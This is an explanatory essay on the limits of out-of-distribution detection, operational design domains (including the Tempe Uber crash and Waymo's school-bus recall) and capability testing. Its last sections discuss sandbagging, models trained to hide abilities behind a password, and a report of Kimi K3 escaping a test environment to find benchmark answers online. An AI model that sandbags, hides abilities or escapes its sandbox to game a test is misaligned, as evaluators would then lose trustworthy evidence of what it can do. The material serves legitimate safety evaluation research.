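*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how much depends on that last assumption. Suppose a system starts to receive more unusual inputs than before. Unknown inputs that look just like the most unusual known ones may have arrived, or the known inputs may have changed. Unlabelled data can look identical in both cases. A detector that has to keep its false alarm rate at or below a in the second case can catch at most a share a / (α + a(1 − α)) of the unknown inputs in the first. With a at 5% and α at 10%, that is 34%. Labels for some of the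 recent inputs could tell the two cases apart, but somebody would have to collect them.

### What a publisher would have to declare

A declaration that a classifier "rejects unknown inputs" is incomplete without a description of those inputs. Zero open space risk prevents errors only if unknown inputs fall outside the chosen radius around the training examples. The distance-based guarantee requires a minimum gap between known and unknown inputs, and the closure-based guarantee requires that the known region belong to an assumed family and contain no unknown inputs. Liu and colleagues' guarantee allows known and unknown inputs to mix, but it requires a limit on the share of unknown inputs in the sample and that they come from a source that does not change.

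Some operators can make such a statement true. A factory that sorts 12 kinds of bolt can control what reaches the camera and can refuse to stock a thirteenth kind that looks too much like the others. The operator of a driverless car can't control what crosses the road.

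## Can a system tell that an input is outside its list? The experiments

Experiments can measure how often systems detect that an input is outside their list. Researchers usually train a classifier on some classes, hold back others, and test it on images from both groups. A detector scores each image by how familiar it seems. The usual summary measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a random image from a known class scores higher than a random image from an unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

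### OpenMax and better classifiers

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, the first open-set method for deep neural networks. OpenMax uses the raw scores that a network gives every class before converting them into probabilities. A photograph of a hammerhead shark gets a high score for "hammerhead", fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales, and low scores for baseballs. OpenMax stores the average pattern of scores for each class and measures how far a new image's pattern is from the averages for its ten highest-scoring classes.

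If the distance is large compared with the distances for the most unusual training images, OpenMax moves part of that class's score to an extra class called "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if no class's probability reaches a set threshold.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, using a network that knew 1,000 ImageNet classes. Known classes appeared in 50,000 of the images and other classes in 15,000. The remaining 15,000 were "fooling" images, which people can't recognise as anything but which the network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best simple threshold on the network's probabilities, and 9,847 more than the network with no means of rejection. If that network had rejected every unknown and fooling image without changing its results on the known classes, it would have handled 30,000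 more correctly. OpenMax was least likely to reject close relatives of known classes, such as another species of shark, because their patterns of scores were too similar to those of the known classes.

Other researchers later designed more elaborate detectors. But Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that a detector's AUROC correlated closely with the classifier's accuracy on known classes (0.95 on small benchmarks). The simplest detector rejects an image when the classifier's top score is low. After they trained the classifier for longer and on more varied images, this detector beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

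On ImageNet, better classifiers tended to be better at rejecting unknown classes. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Resemblance also affected the difficulty of the task far more than openness did, an older measure that only counts classes. A model that is better at rejecting unknown classes may still miss many of them.

### Missing features and new ones

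*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that such detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On this account, a network that has learnt to find fur, ears and wheels gives low scores to a photograph of a jellyfish because it finds none of them.

This account predicts two kinds of failure. If a photograph shows a dog beside an unexploded shell, the detector may not react to the shell because the dog has plenty of familiar features. The detector may also accept a wolf, which has most of the features of a dog. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this second problem the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently label new classes as similar known ones.

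Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring rules can't fix this. A network trained only to separate trucks from cars doesn't need to learn what separates either from a dog, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. A detector that measured distance between the network's features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

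Low confidence is an unreliable sign of an unlisted object, as the earlier lorry example showed. A photograph of two listed objects can also produce low confidence, because both labels fit. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 ImageNet models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of images from known classes. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the images from outside those classes.

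The common remedies also had limits in these experiments. One remedy is to train the network with an extra class for everything else. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "everything else". It could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. The extra class worked only for unknown objects that resembled its examples.

The number of features a model learns grows slowly with its size. Li and colleagues trained a separate program on the features of the largest model they tested, using labelled examples of both known and unknown images. No real detector has labelled examples of the unknown images it will meet, yet the program's AUROC on a difficult test was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

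### Removing the right label

That largest model had already trained on images from across the internet. Such training data may include almost anything that people photograph, which makes "unknown" harder to define. With vision-language models such as CLIP, the user also supplies the list of labels, which researchers call the query set.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that vision-language models still have a closed list, which is now the query set. They tested six classifiers, including CLIP, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Each classifier labelled every photograph twice, first with all 1,000 class names in the query set and then with every name except the correct one, so any label it chose the second time was wrong. A system that could tell when an object's name was missing from its list would have been much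 less confident the second time.

The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the correct answers from the first round and reject the answers from the second. When they set it to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of accepted answers were correct, depending on the classifier. The rest were labels given to objects that weren't on the list. When they raised the threshold until 95% of accepted answers were correct, even the best classifier kept only 11% of its correct answers.

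The first result depends partly on how often unlisted objects appear. They made up half of this test, a larger share than most users would encounter. If they made up a tenth, the share of CLIP's accepted answers that were correct would rise from 46% to about 89%, ignoring its ordinary mistakes on listed objects. But CLIP would still accept about 69% of the unlisted objects at the same threshold.

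Miller and colleagues also tested seven object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture. With thresholds that kept 95% of correct detections, at best 22% of the accepted detections were correct. The link Vaze and colleagues reported between accuracy and rejection held for the six classifiers but not the detectors. ViLD, the most accurate detector, was the worst at separating correct detections from unlisted objects.

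### Why a longer list did worse

Miller and colleagues tested whether adding more labels would help, using nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree of meanings. They chose words related to the ImageNet classes, but not their closest relatives. As the query set grew, the classifiers made more mistakes on listed objects and became worse at separating correct answers from unlisted objects.

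The first effect occurs because the classifier picks the label that matches best, so each added label is another that could match better than the correct one. Suppose each wrong label has a one in 10,000 chance of matching a picture better than the correct label does, independently of the others. The classifier would then be wrong about 10% of the time with 1,000 labels and about 63% of the time with 10,000. Real labels are not independent, but adding labels still makes errors more likely.

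More labels can also make unlisted objects harder to reject. A picture of an unlisted object is more likely to resemble one of the labels, so its best match may look stronger. A listed object's probability is also spread over more alternatives, which lowers the probability of the correct label.

The earlier objection to enumeration was that nobody could finish the list. With these classifiers, each name added to the list also makes the existing names less reliable.

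Miller and colleagues had more success with meaningless labels. They added random strings such as "braxl" and rejected any picture that matched one of them best. With 2,500 strings, the classifier ImageBind wrongly labelled 22,872 of the 50,000 unlisted objects, down from all of them. But its accuracy on listed objects fell from 77% to 68%. For some classifiers, the strings mainly caught low-confidence errors that a threshold would have removed anyway.

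### Benchmarks from 2026

Two newer benchmarks test whether models recognise unusual things at all. This matters for the floor because a model can fail to recognise some examples of a class on its list.

OODBench, which Lin, Bai and colleagues published in February 2026, uses common objects such as people, animals and vehicles. The researchers looked for photographs in which the object was easy to overlook, perhaps because it was in the background or had an unusual form. They used two older vision-language models to help choose them. A photograph went into the "simple" group if only one model rated the object's name a poor match for the picture, and into the "hard" group if both did. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. There are two for each object, one like "Does this image contain a car?" and the same question with "not", so a model that always answers yes gets 50%.

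The ten models tested included GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, but none from 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Simple group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 73 | 65 |
| Gemini | 91 | 72 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 93 | 69 | 66 |
| InternVL2.5 (8B) | 92 | 72 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 90 | 65 | 69 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (8B) | 85 | 65 | 63 |

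Asking the models to work step by step raised Gemini's score on the hard group to 73% but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary photographs to 78%. Current models may do better throughout. Lin and colleagues deliberately selected difficult pictures, so the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in normal use. Still, they show that a listed capability such as "recognises cars" can hold for nearly all ordinary photographs and fail for many others.

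The second benchmark, OODConceptBench, comes from *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) and covers much rarer things. The researchers wrote 560 short phrases in seven categories, including fictional objects, culturally specific items and fine textures. They collected 30,752 images from web searches and image generators. A harder subset contains the 14,285 images that an early CLIP model matched poorly with their phrases.

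The experiment tested 37 models released between 2021 and 2025, all related to CLIP and none of them chat models. A model counted as recognising a concept if the match between the image and the concept's phrase exceeded the model's threshold. Each model's threshold was set so that only 5% of 2,000 background images, such as pictures of pets and handwritten digits, would match any of the phrases.

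The best model recognised 80% of the full set and 60% of the harder subset. Average recognition on the harder subset was 23% for models released in 2021, 48% for 2022, 41% for 2023, 51% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The 2023 average would be 46% without two very weak models that recognised 0.5% and 11%. The 2024 and 2025 averages cover only seven models, so they are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

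Recognition fell in five of the seven categories between the 2024 and 2025 groups. On the full set, for example, recognition of culturally specific items fell from 81% to 66%. Replacing a model with a newer one could therefore make an entry on the old capability list false, even if the average score went up.

### Questions that have no answer

A chatbot has no query set, but it does receive questions it cannot properly answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 language models would decline such questions. Their 20 datasets include questions whose answers nobody knows, questions based on false assumptions, and questions that leave out necessary information. For instance, a model can't say how long a train journey will take if the user hasn't said where it starts.

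Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on. This may be because rewarding correct final answers gives a model little practice at declining.

A model can fail to decline an input even when it has detected that it should. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem cannot be solved, but still answer it. The paper also proposes a method that makes them decline more often. This is more encouraging than the results of Li and colleagues, whose classifiers often lacked the information needed to reject an input, because training can teach a model to act on information it already has.

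Both studies date from mid-2025, so their figures don't describe current models. A model that declined every unanswerable question could still go outside its list of skills. For example, a request for a forged letter is answerable, so a model that can write one wouldn't decline for lack of knowledge, even if forgery isn't on the list.

### High averages and worst cases

Detectors can score very well on average when the unknown inputs are very different from the known ones. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a multimodal language model to generate classes that are not on the list, and reject images that match those classes. They tested this on lists of birds, cars, food and pets, with unrelated photographs of scenery, textures and nature as the unknown images. The average AUROC was 0.996. With thresholds that kept 95% of the known images, the detector accepted 1.4%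 of the unknown ones.

Individual results varied around that average. With the list of birds, the detector accepted 0.02% of the texture photographs but 15% of those from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. A user who had seen only the first figure would have badly underestimated the second.

A detector with a high average score can also fail completely on one kind of input. Suppose a test contains 100 kinds of unknown object in equal numbers, and a detector ranks 99 kinds below every known image but ranks the last kind above every known image. Its AUROC is 0.99, although it accepts the last kind every time. Li and colleagues found a milder case in a set of texture photographs, where all the confidence-based detectors they tried did no better than guessing on the "striped" class.

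The choice of known images matters as well. Luo and colleagues ran a conventional rejection test with different sets of known images but the same unknown ones, from OODConceptBench. The AUROC was 0.83 when the known images were photographs of pets. It fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing, when they were small pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of 100 everyday classes.

More benchmarks would reveal more of these failures, but no collection of benchmarks can rule out the rest. The theorem mentioned earlier, from *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021), implies that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter. A publisher can still report that a detector rejected 98% of a named collection of photographs, which is useful to someone who expects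 similar photographs.

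## Does a declared operating domain cover what happens inside it?

An operational design domain (ODD) records the streets, speeds and weather that an operator has chosen for a driverless car. A narrow ODD should reduce how often the car meets something its designers never considered. But the operator can't control what crosses the road, and the ODD doesn't specify what people and vehicles will do there.

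### How engineers write a domain

An ODD usually lists parameters and their permitted ranges. It may also state how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a safe landing speed depends on the weather, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses an operating domain for a program that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, no more than 4 degrees to either side of its approach line, and tilted no more than 10 degrees. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in clear daylight.

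A declared operating domain can omit a parameter that turns out to matter. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "novelty" for inputs that satisfy every listed condition but would have been outside the domain if engineers had listed one more. For example, if a car's domain covers rain and fog but doesn't mention the height of the sun, a street where low sun blinds the camera is inside the domain as written.

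The international standard ISO 21448 deals with harm that road vehicles can cause even when no part has broken, such as when a working camera system mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers confirm that the car copes | Developers change the design or restrict the domain |
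| **Unknown** | No action needed, though testing may reveal some | Developers search for these through road tests and simulation |

Once testers discover a hazard, developers can reduce it. Nobody can count the undiscovered hazards, so the standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that every hazard is listed. All four kinds of scenario can occur inside an operating domain.

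### The stated domain and the learned region

People describe an operating domain in terms of roads and weather, but a trained component responds to pixels, so the inputs it handles well may not match the description. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the detector may also fail to learn a rare European sign because few training pictures show it. It may also miss a sign because of how its developers set up the training. Checking that the car is in Europe would catch neither of these failures inside the domain.

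Dario and colleagues measured this mismatch in their runway program. They added three monitors that can reject an image or the program's answer. The first uses the aircraft's position and tilt to check whether it is inside the domain. The second compares the image's brightness and three other visual properties with those of the training images. The third checks whether the model's internal signals resemble those that accompanied correct answers in training. The table gives results as percentages of all 2,212 test images.

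| Monitor | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Visual properties | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal signals | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The domain monitor removed about a fifth of the images. The model was wrong on 22% of those and on 20% of the images inside the domain, so being inside the domain made little difference to its accuracy. All three monitors together halved the number of wrong answers, but they also rejected so many right ones that 18% of the accepted answers were still wrong.

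These error rates are high partly because Dario and colleagues used a small model and counted a roughly placed outline of the runway as an error. Their domain monitor also had no weather data. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

Engineers can instead derive the domain from recorded data. In the method that Christensen and colleagues propose, each recorded condition i gives any new condition x a score α_i(x), which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ. The combined score is

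α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x))(1 − α_2(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

and x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. For example, two records that score 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.8.

The researchers tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. They set the threshold to exclude about 10% of conditions like those recorded. More than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the true domain for one system and 46% for the other, because the records did not cover the rest.

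A domain derived this way shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. It may include dangerous conditions if the records do. Christensen and colleagues therefore treat safety inside the domain as a separate question and refer readers to ISO 21448.

Most domains also omit how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%, although both have covered every kind of animal on the list. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the listed conditions so that tests can match real use, but engineers can do this only for conditions they have thought to include.

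### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software would engage only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. The car was on one of five such routes in the Tempe area, an 11.2-mile loop. Uber also limited testing there to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed testing at night. The car was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry city street with working street lights, so it met all these conditions.

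The car's perception software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It used the label to assign a likely goal, such as continuing along a lane, and combined that goal with the object's past positions to predict a path. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians and tracked their movement.

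Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its past positions. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, and it kept changing the label it did give her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
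| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software relabelled the woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road like a car or a cyclist. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that steering would no longer avoid her and that a collision was imminent.

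Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this would prevent the collision, but not if it would only reduce the force of the impact. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

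Earlier recognition could have prevented the crash even with those limits. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. From 45 mph, it would have stopped the car in about 42 metres, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, which was 3.5 seconds after it began tracking her.

### Why the operator did not intervene

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

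The Board also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, rarely checked videos of its operators, and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

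The software's mistakes were only part of the explanation. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber expected a test system to make mistakes, but it relied on one poorly supervised person to correct them.

### What the domain left out

The car was on its permitted route, so the restriction on where it could drive itself worked. But the software's list of how people might behave on that route left out crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included these encounters. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a known hazard that Uber had not adequately controlled.

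The problem remained even after Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators on those trips could take over when the software failed, so a good record is weak evidence of what the software would do without their help.

Detecting an unlisted input improves safety only if the system responds cautiously. The software had a label for unknown objects, "other", and applied it to the woman 5.2 seconds before impact. This did not help her, because the software assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was.

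After the crash, Uber added "crossing outside a crosswalk" to the list of goals that the software could assign. It also made the software depend less on the list. The revised software keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, and brakes in an emergency even if it can't avoid the collision. These two changes could help with objects and behaviours that nobody has listed.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is evidence that Uber fixed the failure it knew about, but a replay of one crash can't show how the software would handle a different unexpected situation.

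### School buses in 2025 and 2026

In a more recent case, Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to correct software that could let its driverless robotaxis pass a stopped school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that all affected cars had the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, but that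 Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The inquiry does not establish that the fix failed. If Waymo's cars drove many more miles after the fix than before it, most incidents could have come after it even if the rate fell. Calculating the rate for each period would require the number of incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars passed or waited for.

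Still, the case extends the lesson from Tempe. Developers can list a situation, and even issue a fix for it, without ensuring that the car handles it correctly every time. Uber's software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, but a stopped school bus is an obvious item for any American list of driving situations, and the law states what drivers must do. Reuters reports that the defect could make cars pass a bus after first slowing or stopping, which suggests that they often responded to the bus but then moved off too soon.

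### The defence of restricted domains

Defenders of operating domains reply that driverless cars should be compared with human drivers, who also handle some situations badly. They argue that a company can start with easy roads, monitor its cars, correct the failures it finds and expand gradually. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano reported in 2025 that the company's cars, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities.

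That is strong evidence that driverless cars can be safer on average within their domains. But the figures come from the company and end in January 2025, before the school-bus recall and before the work-zone incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways. The distance is also too short to compare deaths reliably, since Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each fatal crash.

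A restricted domain can also reduce the harm from events that nobody predicted. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop and 25 mph. Braking at a constant 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but 9 from 25 mph. The lower speed limit helps whether the object ahead is a pedestrian, a loose wheel or something the software can't label.

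Crash rates do not measure every failure inside a domain. A self-driving car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds miles to the company's record but no crash. To find out whether cars stop for school buses, regulators have to count how often they do.

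## Can testing show that an unlisted ability is absent?

Counting failures works when testers know what to count, but developers of general-purpose models also want to know whether a model has dangerous abilities that appear on no list. For example, a chatbot that writes programs might be able to break into computers. Developers usually check by asking the model to try, and if it fails, they would like to conclude that it lacks the ability.

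### Why a failure sets no ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test might have passed with other prompts, tools or training.

A model's score depends on the elicitation method testers use. Its full ability is the highest score any possible method would produce. Testers observe only the highest score from the methods they have tried, which can't exceed the full ability but can be far below it.

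GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% on the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, described earlier, shows how large this gap can be. Meta, which released the benchmark in 2024, concluded from the first tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt computer security "in their present states". Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, objected that the test was unrealistically difficult. The model was given a program's source code and had to produce a single answer, without writing out its reasoning. A human expert would read the code, try an input, see what happened and try again.

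Their system, Naptime, let the model work that way. The model could look up parts of the code, run calculations in Python and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's percentage scores in their experiments, counting its best attempt at each task.

| Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 2 | 12 | 20 |
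| Naptime | 71 | 100 | 100 |

Every success with Meta's prompt was a partial solution, which earned half marks. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected the score to level off at about 50%, however many attempts they allowed. Testers could easily have mistaken that plateau for the model's limit.

Small changes to a prompt can matter too. Naptime's prompt didn't mention that the model had to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%.

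Testers can't tell when they have elicited the most a model can do, because they can't try every prompt, tool and training run, and they don't understand a network's workings well enough to calculate what the best combination would achieve. Even if their last ten ideas brought no improvement, another might. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from material in its prompt, so a model that lacks one part of a skill might learn that part from a manual that a user pastes in.

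A test result may not establish even a floor, because a system can pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. In another part of CyberSecEval 2, models had to crash programs through memory errors. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% with Naptime, but many of the programs contained an easy, unintended way to crash them. Without that shortcut, the score was 55%. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

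### What the tester cannot perceive

Apart from poor elicitation, Mahran (2026) examines a limit in what testers can perceive in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Testers, whether people or other models, can't give credit for distinctions they don't perceive.

Mahran describes each agent by a partition of its inputs, which groups together the inputs that the agent can't tell apart. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends on an input only through what the agent perceives, so two inputs that look the same to it must get the same reply.

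The theory's basic test is the echo test. The tester sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. A smaller version of Mahran's example uses four inputs, each a worked solution whose answer is 3 or 8 and whose reasoning is valid or flawed. The tester reads only the answer, so it can't tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer.

Three systems take the test. P reads the reasoning and the answer, Q reads only the answer, and R reads the reasoning but mistakes every 8 for a 3.

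| Solution sent | Tester sees | P replies | Q replies | R replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 3 | 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | 3 | Flawed, 3 | Valid, 3 | Flawed, 3 |
| Valid, 8 | 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 8 | 8 | Flawed, 8 | Valid, 8 | Flawed, 3 |

P and Q pass on all four inputs because the tester sees the right answer each time. R fails on both solutions that end in 8. If R replied with an 8 every time, it would instead fail on both solutions that end in 3.

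One of Mahran's two main theorems covers P and Q. If a system can tell apart every pair of inputs that the tester can, and every input has an acceptable reply, the system has the perception needed to pass any test that the tester can grade. Inputs that the tester can't tell apart have the same acceptable replies, so the system only needs to work out which group of such inputs a given input belongs to, and it can always do that. The other theorem covers R. If a system can't tell two inputs apart, and no reply is acceptable for both, it must fail on at least one of them.

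A pass therefore shows only that the system can make every distinction the tester can. P and Q have both shown that they can tell 3 from 8, but their results don't reveal that P can also recognise flawed reasoning and Q can't. Harder problems wouldn't reveal this either if the tester still read only the answers. A tester who also read the reasoning would fail Q on the flawed solutions and show that P can do more than the first test established, but this tester would miss some distinctions too.

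Glazunov and Brand's experiments show how a more sensitive test can raise a model's score. With Meta's prompt and a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% on the memory-error tests. It scored 32% when they added AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes such errors easier to detect. The model had no extra help, but the testers could now detect more of its successes.

Mahran's theorems concern discrimination, meaning what a system can tell apart. Discrimination is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. A program that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly and may still be unable to solve any problem. However, a system that can't make a distinction lacks any ability that depends on it. For example, if a program receives only greyscale pictures, and a red apple and a green one produce identical pictures, it can't reliably sort them by colour.

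Testers can seldom show from behaviour alone that a system cannot tell two inputs apart. Failing the echo test shows this only if the system would have passed if it could. R is certain to fail only if the tester tries both a 3 and an 8, and nobody can try every pair of inputs to a language model. The theory also treats perception as all or nothing, although real systems may partly notice a difference.

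R could also pass by chance. If it answers 3 or 8 at random, it has a one in four chance of passing on both members of a pair. If the tester repeats each input five times, the chance of passing every time falls below one in a thousand.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers have no proof of what a model can't do when they decide whether to release it. In many of their safety cases, they argue that the model couldn't cause a certain harm even if nobody tried to stop it. This is called an inability argument. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues describe how it works in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Developers list the abilities the harm would require and how those abilities depend on one another. They then test each ability and combine the results into an estimate of whether the model could cause the harm.

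The argument has four assumptions:

1. The developers have identified every ability that could lead to the harm.
2. The tests cover all these abilities, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
3. The tasks are realistic enough for the results to carry over to real use.
4. The elicitation brings out nearly everything the model can do, or the developers know how to estimate the rest.

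For example, a developer might argue that a model can't help with a cyberattack because it can't find flaws in software. That argument would violate the first assumption, because an attacker could tell the model about a known flaw and ask it to write the exploit. The fourth assumption also requires that the model isn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

Balesni and colleagues say that developers have not confidently satisfied many of the assumptions their arguments need, and they know of no agreed procedure for checking that a list of harmful abilities is complete. But they treat a safety case as an argument that an outcome is improbable, so evidence for each assumption can strengthen the case without proving that the outcome is impossible. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that a model's failure on a test is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. The strength of that evidence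 therefore depends largely on how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

Fine-tuning can make a failure more informative. Testers train the model on good solutions to tasks like those in the test and then give it new tasks of the same kind. If it still fails, a badly worded prompt and sandbagging are both less likely explanations.

Researchers have hidden abilities in models and then tried to recover them. Mahran describes experiments in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues found that better prompts were enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, however, one model whose ability they had suppressed by another method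 regained it only after fine-tuning.

If fine-tuning on a few examples can recover a hidden ability, a model that fails with every prompt may still succeed after such training. Failure after thorough fine-tuning is therefore much better evidence that the ability is absent than failure with prompts alone.

The researchers also knew which ability they had hidden and what a good solution looked like. Balesni and colleagues point out that the demonstrations must come from a source at least as capable as the model and suit the way the model works best. If a model is good at solving physics problems by simulation, training it on algebraic solutions could make it look less capable than it is. The model must also be unable to resist the training. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply demonstrations of an ability that no human has.

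Developers can occasionally argue that a system lacks an ability because of how it was built, without relying on tests. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that can't process audio because its designers built it only for text. The argument is weaker for an autonomous agent, which might find and install a program that transcribes speech.

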